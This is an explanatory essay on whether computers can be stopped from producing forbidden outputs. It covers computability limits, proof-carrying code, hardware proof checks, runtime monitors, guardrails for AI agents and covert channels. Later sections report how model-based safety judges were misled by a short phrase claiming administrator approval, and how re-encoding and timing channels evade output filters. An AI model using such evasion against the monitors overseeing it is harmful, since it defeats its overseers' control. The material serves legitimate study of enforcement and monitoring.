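# Preventing a general-purpose computer from producing certain outputs without locking it down

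## What a general-purpose computer is and what it means to forbid an output

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can run any program its memory and speed allow, including programs that imitate other machines. Laptops are general-purpose computers, and so are the processors inside phones and games consoles, even if the manufacturer restricts what buyers can do with them. A mechanical adding machine is not general-purpose because its gears limit it to one job.

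A general-purpose computer will copy a film, drive a printer that makes a gun part, or run a language model that writes instructions for a weapon as readily as it does anything else. A forbidden output is a text, image, file or signal that someone other than the computer's owner wants it never to produce. The owner here is the person who physically holds the machine and can change its software. Restricting an owner who wants the output is harder than restricting someone who uses somebody else's computer, as at work or school, where the owner supports the restriction.

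### The universal machine and the stored program

The idea of one machine for every task comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary device with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. For each condition and scanned symbol, a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which condition comes next. One of Turing's examples has a table of four lines and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever.

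Turing then turned these tables into numbers. In the first line of the example, a machine in condition 1 on a blank square prints 0, moves right and goes to condition 2. Turing wrote condition 1 as DA, a blank as D, 0 as DC, a move right as R and condition 2 as DAA, so the line becomes DADDCRDAA, with a semicolon to close it. Replacing each character with a digit (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 5 for R, 7 for the semicolon) gives 3133253117. All four lines together give a 47-digit number, and anyone who has it can rebuild the table.

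Once a machine is described as a string of symbols, that description can go on another machine's tape. Turing worked out the table of a single machine, the universal machine, that reads such a description from the start of its tape and prints whatever the described machine would have printed. It writes out the described machine's successive states, looking up each step in the description.

Engineers turned this into hardware in the 1940s. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on June 30th*, the first documented argument for keeping instructions and data in one large memory was John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, a planned American computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained that a typical instruction in such a memory might be the digits 6809430217, meaning add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and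 put the result back in 4302. The final 17 selects addition. Nothing about the digits marks them as an instruction, and in another position they could be a bank balance. A program is a kind of data, which other programs can copy, alter or carry out. Software on one computer can therefore simulate any other computer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* notes. Turing added that the imitating machine needs enough storage, enough speed and a new program for each machine it imitates.

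This is why removing a function from a computer differs from removing a part from a car. Suppose a manufacturer sells a computer that cannot play a certain film format. The owner can install a program that imitates an unmodified computer and play the film inside it. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to stop the computer from running such programs. But they use the same additions, comparisons and jumps as a spreadsheet or a tax program, so removing those operations would disable most other software too.

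A blacklist of exact program texts can never be complete, because every program has endlessly many variants that behave identically. Turing pointed out that adding an irrelevant line to a machine's table gives another table for the same machine, and he illustrated this by printing a second, longer number for the 0-and-1 example.

### Doctorow's argument

The best-known statement of what general-purpose computing means for law is *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), a talk that the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave to a hackers' congress in Berlin. Doctorow set out to explain why legislators keep asking for something engineers cannot deliver, and he did not attribute it to stupidity. He argued that legislators who are not experts often make good technical law because they rely on rules of thumb, one of which concerns whether a technology is simple and general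 or complex and specialised.

A general-purpose computer has no part that can be left out to stop it from running spreadsheets, even though it is complicated and seems to have separate features for spreadsheets and games. Complex things usually do have features that a regulator can remove without ruining the rest. People may dispute the evidence for banning hands-free phones in cars, for example, but a car without the phone is still a car. A computer is more like a wheel in this respect. Bank robbers use wheels to get away, but no parliament would regulate wheels to stop bank robbery, because nobody can make a wheel that works for honest people and fails for robbers.

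Doctorow concluded from this that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the one that somebody dislikes, a claim that has shaped the debate since. The nearest approximation is a full computer with extra software that watches the owner. Doctorow applied this to "appliances", the single-purpose boxes that companies sell for streaming music or playing games. The motor in a blender can only blend, but the computer in a music player can still run every program. The maker has added controls that stop the owner from installing software, seeing which programs are running or shutting them off. Doctorow's example was Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld games console that checked whether anyone had altered its built-in software and disabled itself if so. If an appliance is a full computer plus controls, the forbidden ability is still in the machine, and whoever commands the controls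 decides whether it can be used.

The computer scientist Edward Felten had made the technical half of the argument nine years earlier in *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, on what is now the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He wrote that a designer can build either a machine that can do everything other computers can do or a device that can do only a vanishingly small fraction of it. Felten admitted that he had no simple explanation for non-specialists and asked readers for one. The winning answer, which he published in the CITP post *Kling*, came from Arnold Kling, who compared a limited-purpose computer to a spoken language that can express only some thoughts.

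Felten answered objections from two readers in Princeton CITP's *More on the Almost-General-Purpose Language*. Seth Finkelstein argued that a regulator need only make a thing extremely difficult to express, not impossible. Felten replied that if a computer language makes something difficult, some programmer will write a library (a package of ready-made code) that makes it easy for everyone else, much as a speaker coins a word and teaches it to others. Eric Albert argued that better technology might make restrictions on online speech enforceable. Felten conceded that enforcement might become more accurate, but argued that restriction on that scale does huge collateral damage. This is a claim about the harm of restriction, and it is weaker than the claim that "there is no in-between".

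In *The internet was made for privacy*, a 2025 post on his site Pluralistic, Doctorow still argues that there is no such thing as "Turing-complete minus one", where "Turing-complete" means able to carry out any computation that a universal machine can. He also says that every computer can run every program, which leaves out Turing's conditions about storage and speed. Those conditions matter because a program that needs more memory than the machine has will not run on it in any useful way, even if no control software blocks it.

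Universality means that the hardware keeps the ability to produce a forbidden output after controls are added, but how hard the owner will find it to bypass those controls depends on their design. A universal machine can print any computable sequence once somebody provides the description. It cannot play a film that the owner has no copy of, or print a recipe that neither the owner nor any program on the machine has or can work out. Withholding that information from the owner is a separate task from controlling the computer, and Turing's result does not rule it out.

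### What a rule can target and what it can aim for

People who want to forbid something on computers often don't distinguish between the program, its output and its effect in the world. Doctorow's talk has examples of each. A ban on publishing software that unlocks films targets a program, a ban on writing certain numbers on the internet targets an output, and a rule against interfering with air traffic control targets an effect.

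Programs, outputs and effects do not correspond one to one. Many programs can produce the same output, as Turing's padded tables show, and one program can produce a limitless number of outputs, as the universal machine shows. An output may have no effect until something else acts on it. Doctorow pointed to design files, already circulating in 2011, for converting AR-15 rifles to fully automatic fire. The file and the signals sent to the machine that makes the part are both computer outputs, but the harm requires the finished part and someone to fit it. Because a 3D printer works only when connected to a computer, a rule about gun parts could apply to the design program, the file, the printer or the person.

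The choice of target also decides who bears the restriction. Regulators could once treat a radio's properties as fixed at the factory, but different software can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air traffic transmitter. According to Doctorow, when the US Federal Communications Commission first considered such radios, it asked for comment on whether they should all sit inside computers that run only trusted software. Such a requirement would have restricted the programs on every radio to prevent interference from a few.

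People who write a rule may also want different degrees of success. The most ambitious aim is to make the output impossible. For anything that copies easily, this means stopping every owner, because if one buyer extracts the music from a protected disc and shares it, everybody can have it. *CD DRM*, a Princeton CITP draft by Felten and a co-author, acknowledges this problem for digital rights management (DRM), the technical restrictions on what a buyer's machine may do with a copyrighted work. It concludes that record labels could not sensibly be trying to stop online sharing, and must be trying either to stop large numbers of ordinary customers from making copies for friends or to charge them extra for doing so.

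That is the second aim, to make producing the output require more money, time or skill. One commenter on the draft thought it had dismissed the labels' case too quickly, since copies take time to appear online and an economist could put a price on each day of delay. This is a fair point, and it applies well beyond music. A restriction that everyone expects to fail eventually may still be worth having if the output is most valuable, or most dangerous, early on.

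The third aim is to make the output traceable, so that the owner can produce it but someone can find out afterwards who did. This doesn't restrict the computer, but it reduces privacy. Teaching slides from the University of Washington describe the version for copyrighted works, in which the seller puts a unique serial number on each copy, records who bought it, and blames that buyer when duplicates turn up. According to the slides, this can limit copying but not use, and the seller must check every buyer's identity, keep track of who has each copy and monitor how copies spread.

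### Four kinds of owner

Whether a restriction works depends heavily on whom it has to stop. The security specialist Bruce Schneier drew the basic distinction in 2000, in Schneier on Security's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*. Against the average user, almost any countermeasure works. Against a skilled attacker none does, since she controls the computer and can take the protected program apart and disable the checks. A skilled attacker can also package the result as a tool that anyone can operate with a few clicks, and then a system that was secure against nearly everyone is secure against no one. Splitting Schneier's two types further gives four owners:

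- The accepting owner agrees with the restriction, or does not mind it, and leaves it in place. A parent who installs a filter on the family computer is one.
- The casual owner would like the forbidden output but will not spend effort on it. A warning, a missing menu item or an hour's work is enough to stop this person.
- The determined owner will spend days or money, follow difficult instructions and buy equipment, but does not discover new methods.
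- The publishing expert finds a way round the restriction and releases a tool that does the work for other people.

The expert who publishes a tool matters most, because the tool lets casual owners do in minutes what even determined owners previously could not do at all. Schneier's examples come from software copy protection, where this happened fast. Unprotected copies of a Stephen King e-book appeared two days after the protected edition went on sale. Still, "nothing works" is too strong as a general law, and Schneier allowed that secure hardware might slow professionals by a few years. Much depends on whether other people can reuse the break. A patch for a program is a file that people can copy and share. If an attack means opening each chip in a laboratory, an expert can publish the method, but others must still do the work themselves, unless the attack yields a secret key that opens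 other machines too.

Schneier also described game companies that gave up on controlling players' own computers and held the final rounds of their tournaments at trade shows, on machines the companies trusted. This solved the cheating problem by putting the computers in the companies' hands. Anyone trying to restrict a machine in a stranger's house can't do the same.

### What a local language model consists of

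Most people use a language model through a company's server, and the company can inspect the request, withhold the answer or close the account. A local model is a file of weights and a program that runs them on the user's own machine, with no server in between.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A competent programmer can write a bare version of the program that runs the model in under a thousand lines. The program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. It then puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, which produces a score for every token that might come next. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to choose the next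 one.

The size of the file decides which computers can run the model. Take one with 8 billion weights and store each weight in 4 bits, a coarse rounding that costs some accuracy:

8,000,000,000 weights × 4 bits = 32,000,000,000 bits = 4,000,000,000 bytes

That is about 4 gigabytes, plus some working memory for the conversation, which fits on an ordinary laptop. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would need 16 gigabytes. The Manchester computer that Turing wrote about in 1950 stored about 165,000 bits, so the 4-gigabyte file would have filled roughly 190,000 such machines. Storage no longer rules out such programs. A November post on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses running Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop; at 4 bits each, those weights would take up 13.5 gigabytes. In Pluralistic (2026), Doctorow mentions using a local chatbot to check posts for typos, as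 one more piece of undemanding software.

A local model consists of weights and a program that runs them, both stored as data on the owner's disk, where the owner can copy, edit or replace them. If the model declines certain requests, the weights or the program cause it to. The program does the same arithmetic as physics simulations and image editors, so a manufacturer has no special operation to remove. A model's output is also harder to check for than a copied film. The film exists as a file before anyone plays it, so a checker could compare it with a list, whereas a model's answer does not exist until someone types a question, and the same content can come out in any wording or language. However, a general-purpose computer does not come with the weights. Training them takes data and a great deal of computation, and somebody has to decide what goes into them and whether to release them.

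Whether a general-purpose computer can be kept from producing certain outputs is therefore too vague a question to have one answer. A more precise question is which outputs can be denied to which kinds of owner while the computer can still run all other programs. Without that last condition, blocking every program would count as a solution. The question should also specify whether the aim is to make the output impossible, difficult or traceable.

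## Checking a program before it runs and while it runs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to let owners install any program except those that produce a forbidden output. It could check each program before it runs, or monitor the program while it runs and intervene when necessary. Computer scientists know fairly precisely what each method can achieve. For simplicity, let the forbidden output be one exact string of characters, S, excluding disguised versions such as S backwards or encrypted.

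### Why no checker can be right about every program

In the 1936 paper that introduced the universal machine, Turing also proved that no machine can decide, for every machine description, whether the described machine will ever print a given symbol. Later writers restated this as the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever.

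The proof assumes that a checker, HALTS(p, x), correctly determines whether any program p stops on any input x. A programmer could then build HALTS into another program, CONTRARY, which takes a program p as its input and computes HALTS(p, p). CONTRARY loops for ever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs for ever". When CONTRARY runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever result HALTS gives for that run. HALTS is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption.

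The result about printing follows by a reduction, an argument that turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Suppose someone had a checker, PRINTS(q), that decides for every program q whether q ever prints S. To find out whether a program p stops on input x, write a new program q with two lines:

1. Run p on x and throw away anything that p prints.
2. Print S.

The new program q reaches its second line only if p stops, so it prints S exactly when p stops on x. PRINTS(q) would therefore determine whether p stops on x. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve for every p and x, so PRINTS cannot exist. The argument works whether S is a single letter or the contents of a film.

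Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. No checker can therefore determine for every program whether it ever outputs the key to a protected film. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which a checker can easily find out.

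Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the first academic papers on computer viruses in the 1980s, defined a virus as a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He showed how to write, for any virus detector, a program that the detector misclassifies. The program runs the detector on its own text, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The virus writer needs a copy of the detector, which is realistic for a product on general sale. If a home computer has a built-in checker, an expert who owns the computer can likewise test programs against it until one gets through.

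### What a checker can still do

Rice's theorem rules out a universal verifier, but it does not rule out control. A checker can keep S from ever appearing without judging every program correctly, for example by refusing to run any program at all. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it cites the theorem among results that it says make both universal verification and absolute control of general-purpose AI impossible.

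A more useful checker passes the programs it can show to be harmless and refuses the rest. Any checker that never passes a bad program must refuse some harmless ones, because a checker that passed every harmless program and no bad ones would be PRINTS, which is impossible. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture in number theory and print S if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, but the checker could show this only by proving the conjecture.

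Another option is to accept only programs written in a restricted language. If each loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, every program stops. Linux similarly refuses small programs that users try to load into the core of the operating system if its checker cannot show that their loops end. The size of the input also needs a limit, even if every program stops. A program could take a number n, run some other program p for n steps, and print S if p has stopped by then. Every run of this program ends, but deciding whether any n makes it print S means deciding whether p ever stops.

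The checker can also limit running time. It can easily find out whether a program prints S within a million steps by running it for that long, and the computer can then stop every program after a million steps. The limit rules out programs that need longer. Checking this way is also impractical for programs that take much input, because the checker must consider every possible input. A 100-character question, written in an alphabet of 100 characters, has 10^200 possible forms.

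A real computer's behaviour is decidable in principle because its memory is finite. Once it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it repeats itself for ever. But a memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, a checker must refuse programs it cannot verify or accept only a narrower range of programs, and the owner loses some harmless software either way.

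### Programs that arrive with a proof

Much of the difficulty lies in making the checker find out for itself whether a strange program is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, gave that work to the supplier. Their method, proof-carrying code, has six steps:

1. Whoever sets the rules for the machine writes a safety rule in formal logic, such as "the program reads only its own ten memory cells".
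2. The supplier writes the program and adds to each loop a note of some fact that holds on every round.
3. A tool goes through the instructions and produces a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the rule.
4. The supplier finds a proof of the formula and sends it along with the program.
5. The receiving machine produces the formula afresh from the program that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes it.
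6. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed without further supervision. Otherwise the machine refuses it.

For example, a program might set i to 0 and then, as long as i is less than 10, read cell i and add 1 to i. Its ten cells are numbered 0 to 9, and the note on the loop is "i is at least 0". The verification condition has three parts. The note holds at the start, because 0 ≥ 0. It still holds after each round, because if i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0. And each read stays within the program's cells, because if i ≥ 0 and i < 10, then i is between 0 and 9. If someone changes the 10 in the program to 11, the last part becomes false for i = 10, so the proof fails and the machine rejects the program. The user therefore does not have to trust the supplier or the network.

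Proof-carrying code works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the MetaMath proof checker, which is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The number of candidate proofs, by contrast, grows exponentially with length. Rice's theorem still applies, so a computer that requires proofs will refuse to run a safe program if nobody has found a proof for it.

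Tegmark and Omohundro also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right in principle, since a full table of the computer's states would prove any safety property that holds. But the table could be far too long to write down, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

### Hardware that refuses unproved programs

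In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the US Senate that chips could check each piece of software before running it (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He argued for using chips because policing the spread of software is essentially impossible, while only a handful of companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. At first the chips might only look for the signature of an authorised producer. Later the software would carry its own proof of safety, which would make licensing authorities unnecessary. Russell said this would replace machines that run anything not known to be malicious with "machines that run nothing unless it's known to be safe", and that the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users.

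Tegmark and Omohundro propose a worldwide standard for "provably compliant hardware", covering devices such as graphics processors, DNA synthesisers and drones. Each device would check a proof before acting. In their example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus, the processors would not run the uncertified AI program, the synthesiser would not make the DNA and the drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, and that nobody could misuse an openly published model in ways the hardware's rules exclude.

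For a local language model, the theorem would be roughly that the weights never produce text in the forbidden set, whatever the prompt and the random choices made during generation. The halting problem doesn't rule out a proof, because a model with a fixed limit on the length of its text performs a finite calculation, but there are too many cases to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a proof would need some general fact about the weights that covers them all.

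Randomness can also make the claim "this model never prints S" false. The standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a chance above zero, unless rounding makes it zero. Unless the program discards low-scoring tokens, every text short enough to fit therefore has some tiny probability, and the theorem would have to set a limit on the probability of printing S.

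The set of forbidden outputs also needs a definition. In the later *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) accepted that "safe" is too vague to prove and suggested requiring proofs about a few plainly unacceptable behaviours, including self-replication, disclosure of classified information and defamation of real people. These are narrower but still hard to define formally. For example, whether a sentence defames someone depends on whether it is true, which is not a fact about the computer.

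*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies this objection to the whole programme. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers proved that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on the human body, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, likewise estimates that proofs about the safety of DNA are something like a thousand years of microbiology away. A commenter on the Alignment Forum essay replied that it attacks a stronger proposal than the real one, which includes synthesisers that provably cannot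 make certain pathogens.

The reply is fair, and it shows where proof could help. Proof can establish that "this machine never assembles a sequence on this list" or that "this program never outputs the bytes of this file", which are both statements about symbols. The essay's objection holds for "this text would not help anyone make a weapon", because that is a statement about an effect in the world.

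Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to prove such things about today's models. They think language models are too messy inside to verify easily, and want AI to discover useful algorithms that people or other AI systems then rewrite as ordinary, provable code. The rewriting might rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. Russell has similar doubts. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a webinar that January, reports that Russell still favoured hardware checks but thought that training giant black boxes might be the wrong way to build systems that need guarantees. On either view, compliant hardware would refuse to run a downloaded model like today's.

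That refusal would have to extend to other software. Approving the program that runs a model while ignoring the weights would achieve nothing, so the approved program would have to reject unproved weights. But an owner could also run the weights with a Python program, which is a text file that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. A proof about the interpreter would have to cover every program anyone might give it. The interpreter would therefore have to reject unproved files too, as would every spreadsheet, game or browser that can carry out instructions from its user.

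The default has to change from "run unless forbidden" to "refuse unless approved", because a list of forbidden programs misses their endless variants and no checker can classify every new program correctly. Some of the programs a checker can't classify would produce the forbidden output, so the computer has to refuse them all. Even an owner who writes ten lines of code then needs a proof that they won't produce that output before trying them.

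A proof is still better for the owner than a signature, because anyone can supply a proof and no official can withhold it for reasons of taste or business. According to Stellar Moments, Russell sees this as a way to avoid concentrating power, but that goes too far, because somebody has to write the rule that all the chips enforce and change it when it turns out to be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this and suggest formal voting procedures for updates. If people other than the owner set the rule, the computer is a locked platform, though its restrictions are unusually predictable.

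### How far AI-written proofs had come by late 2026

People used to object to all of this because proofs took so much work to write. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose proofs of correctness are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Language models suit the work because their mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that the proof checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the model has to try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed many difficult steps by itself but needed an expert as project manager.

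By autumn 2026 the proofs were much larger. In September, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Work on software followed in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the work. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for the kind of processor found in most PCs. The proof covers the machine code itself,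 so a faulty compiler cannot undermine it.

These results support much of what Tegmark and Omohundro forecast in 2023, but the proven properties are modest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the library proofs establish that 239 test programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, given inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of the computer. A program that meets this standard can still print S.

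Similar methods could perhaps prove that many ordinary programs never print one exact string, but they don't define dangerous text. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, which means writing down what a program should do and under which assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

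### A monitor that can only stop the program

A computer can keep any program from printing a given string S by watching its output as it runs and stopping it just before it prints the last character of S. The computer doesn't have to predict whether the program will print S, which no checker can do for every program.

In 2000, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, proved that a monitor of this sort can enforce only safety properties. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) summarises his set-up. The monitor receives the program's actions one at a time, has no information about later actions, and must either accept each action at once or end the run.

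A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite point in the run. Formally, every run σ that breaks the rule has a finite opening part σ′ such that every run beginning with σ′ also breaks it. "The program never prints S" is a safety property, because nothing the program does after printing S can undo the violation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer might still come however long a request has waited.

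Schneider's result holds because any rule that is not a safety property forbids some run that could, at every point, still turn into a permitted one. If the monitor stops the program partway through, it may be cutting off a permitted run. If it never stops the program, the forbidden run goes through.

Schneider described monitors as security automata, which have a set of states and a table of permitted moves. For example, the state of an automaton that prevents a program from printing "cat" records how much of the word the program has just printed.

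| State | Next character is c | Next character is a | Next character is t | Any other character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing matched | go to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1: just printed "c" | stay in 1 | go to 2 | go to 0 | go to 0 |
| 2: just printed "ca" | go to 1 | go to 0 | stop the program | go to 0 |

Suppose the program tries to print "cacat". The first c takes the automaton to state 1, and the first a takes it to state 2. The second c takes it back to state 1, because a new "cat" may be starting, and the second a takes it to state 2 again. At the t, the automaton stops the program, and the screen shows "caca". Programs that never try to print "cat" run exactly as before.

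The same method works for any fixed string, and the monitor needs only one state for each character. It protects a film poorly, because the owner gets everything except the last byte. To stop the output earlier, the rule would have to forbid a short, recognisable piece of the film, but shorter pieces turn up more often in harmless files. Similarly, most of the useful content in instructions for a weapon may be on the screen before the text is plainly forbidden. The method also assumes that the owner cannot switch the monitor off.

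### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress or insert actions and let the program continue. It can therefore hold actions back until it is clear that they are acceptable. Suppose a program must follow every payment with a confirmation. The edit automaton holds the payment back until the program confirms, then releases both actions in order. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot do this, because it has to allow or block the payment before it knows whether a confirmation will follow.

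According to Khoury and Hallé, a monitor that can hold back output can enforce exactly the renewal properties, which are rules that an infinite run obeys if and only if infinitely many of its opening parts obey them. The monitor can release the output it is holding each time the run so far obeys the rule. This works for a language model's answer because the computer can hold the whole text until a filter has checked it, though the owner then waits longer for the first word.

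A monitor cannot hold back an action while it decides whether to allow it if the program needs an outside response to that action. Khoury and Hallé quote an example from Ligatti and colleagues, in which a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether the email should be sent. They therefore sort actions by whether a monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both or only observe them. They class sending an email as an action that a monitor can prevent but cannot perform on the program's behalf.

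Researchers usually require an enforcing monitor to have two properties, which Cassar (2018) calls soundness and transparency in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*. A sound monitor always enforces the rule, and a transparent one leaves a well-behaved program's actions unchanged or at least equivalent. A monitor that blocks all output is therefore sound but not transparent. Transparency corresponds to the demand that a restricted computer should still run everything else.

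### Secrets and single runs

A monitor that watches only one run of a program cannot enforce some rules. Suppose a computer holds a secret bit, 0 or 1, that no program may reveal. One program always prints 1, and another prints the secret. If the secret is 1, both programs print 1, and the output doesn't show which one leaked the secret. Telling them apart requires knowing what each would have printed if the secret had been 0.

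Under the rule computer scientists call noninterference, changing the secret must not change what an outsider can observe. This is a condition on a set of runs, so no single run obeys or violates it, and Khoury and Hallé note that monitors cannot generally enforce such rules. The same applies to checking whether a language model's answer depends on a particular book in its training data, because that requires knowing what the model would have written without the book.

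A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "after reading the secret file, the program sends nothing over the network". This rule is a safety property, and an automaton with two states can enforce it. The automaton moves to the second state when the program first reads the file, and from then on it blocks any attempt to send. But it also blocks unrelated requests, such as one for a weather forecast, if the program makes them after reading the file.

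### Guardrails for AI agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email and bank transfers. A gate receives each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Ray's example is an assistant with three rules: never email personal data to an unapproved recipient, never transfer more than a set sum to anyone in a day, and send nothing after the user withdraws permission.

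The main theorem depends on strong assumptions. The gate must be deterministic and decide before the action takes effect, the action must be irreversible, and a blocked action must have no outside effect. When the gate cannot compute an answer, such as whether an email contains personal data, it uses an oracle, a hypothetical source of answers that are always correct. The gate's memory is a register automaton, a device with finitely many states plus storage for data values and running totals.

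Under these conditions, such a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the register automaton, using the oracle, can recognise every sequence of actions that has not yet broken the rule. The gate enforces the rule by running this automaton and blocking any action that would put the automaton in a forbidden state. Gates are weaker than edit automata. They cannot enforce the rule about payments and confirmations, because they cannot undo a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm.

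The halting problem also limits how well the rules themselves can be checked. If a rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, its rules can imitate any computer program. Ray uses this to prove that no tool can decide, for every set of rules in such a language, whether the rules ever forbid anything. A tool can decide this for a narrower language, in which counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. That language can still express daily payment limits and withdrawn permissions.

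In practice, a gate has to rely on a language model rather than an infallible oracle to judge whether, for example, an email contains personal data, and the model makes mistakes. For a single decision, Ray shows that the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, so extra software using the same information cannot improve on it. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. When Ray set thresholds to miss at most 5 per cent of violations, the method blocked every instruction for every model. This was largely because the sample was small. Only half of the 35 attacks, 17 or 18, were available for setting the threshold, and this kind of guarantee needs at least 19 at the 5 per cent level. At 10 per cent, one model missed only 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless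 instructions.

The judges were also easy to mislead. Adding one 16-token phrase about an administrator's prior approval raised the share of violations they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models in that test.

Ray then ran a small agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without it and in 4 with the strictest gate, which blocked 78 per cent of tool calls and cut the task completion rate from 25 to 18 per cent. A lighter gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and let 30 attacks through, an improvement too small to be statistically reliable. In a separate comparison of 389 paired episodes, 5 attacks succeeded only with the strict gate, because an agent may try something else when a call is blocked. Researchers therefore cannot use recordings of an agent running without a gate to establish how safe it will be with one.

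## Recognising a forbidden output

Even a filter that the owner can neither remove nor alter can fail if the forbidden content is re-encoded, because the content can then leave the computer in a form that the filter doesn't recognise. For example, a filter that stops programs just before they print "cat" doesn't stop a program that prints "dbu", which is "cat" with each letter moved one place later in the alphabet. Anyone who moves the letters back has the forbidden word.

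Adding "dbu" ("cat" with each letter moved forward one place in the alphabet) to the filter's list achieves little. If any letter may stand for any other, "cat" can become any of the 15,600 three-letter strings without a repeated letter (26 × 25 × 24), including "dog" and "sun". A filter that blocked every disguise of "cat" would have to block all of them, though almost everyone who prints "sun" means the sun. The letters alone don't show whether the reader can turn them back into "cat".

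The owner of a general-purpose computer can decode the output after it passes the filter, using a second program, using another machine or, for a short text, by hand.

### Covert channels

Content can also leave through a covert channel, which is something that nobody designed as an output. The computer scientist Butler Lampson named these channels in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), where he asked how a customer could let somebody else's program work on confidential data without the program passing the data on. Blocking the program's files and messages is not enough. A program that uses the processor heavily one second and lightly the next can signal ones and zeros to any other program that measures how busy the machine is.

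Engineers can usually slow a covert channel down, but they can seldom close it. Suppose a program may send only one fixed message but can choose when to send it. If it delays each message by a whole number of seconds from 0 to 63, and the receiver has an accurate clock, each message carries 6 bits, because there are 64 possible delays. If a monitor releases messages only on the minute, the program can still choose whether to send one in any given minute, which gives one bit a minute. The monitor could close that channel by sending a message every minute whether or not the program had one, but engineers would then need similar measures for the processor, the memory, the disk and every other part that programs share. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) treated covert channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

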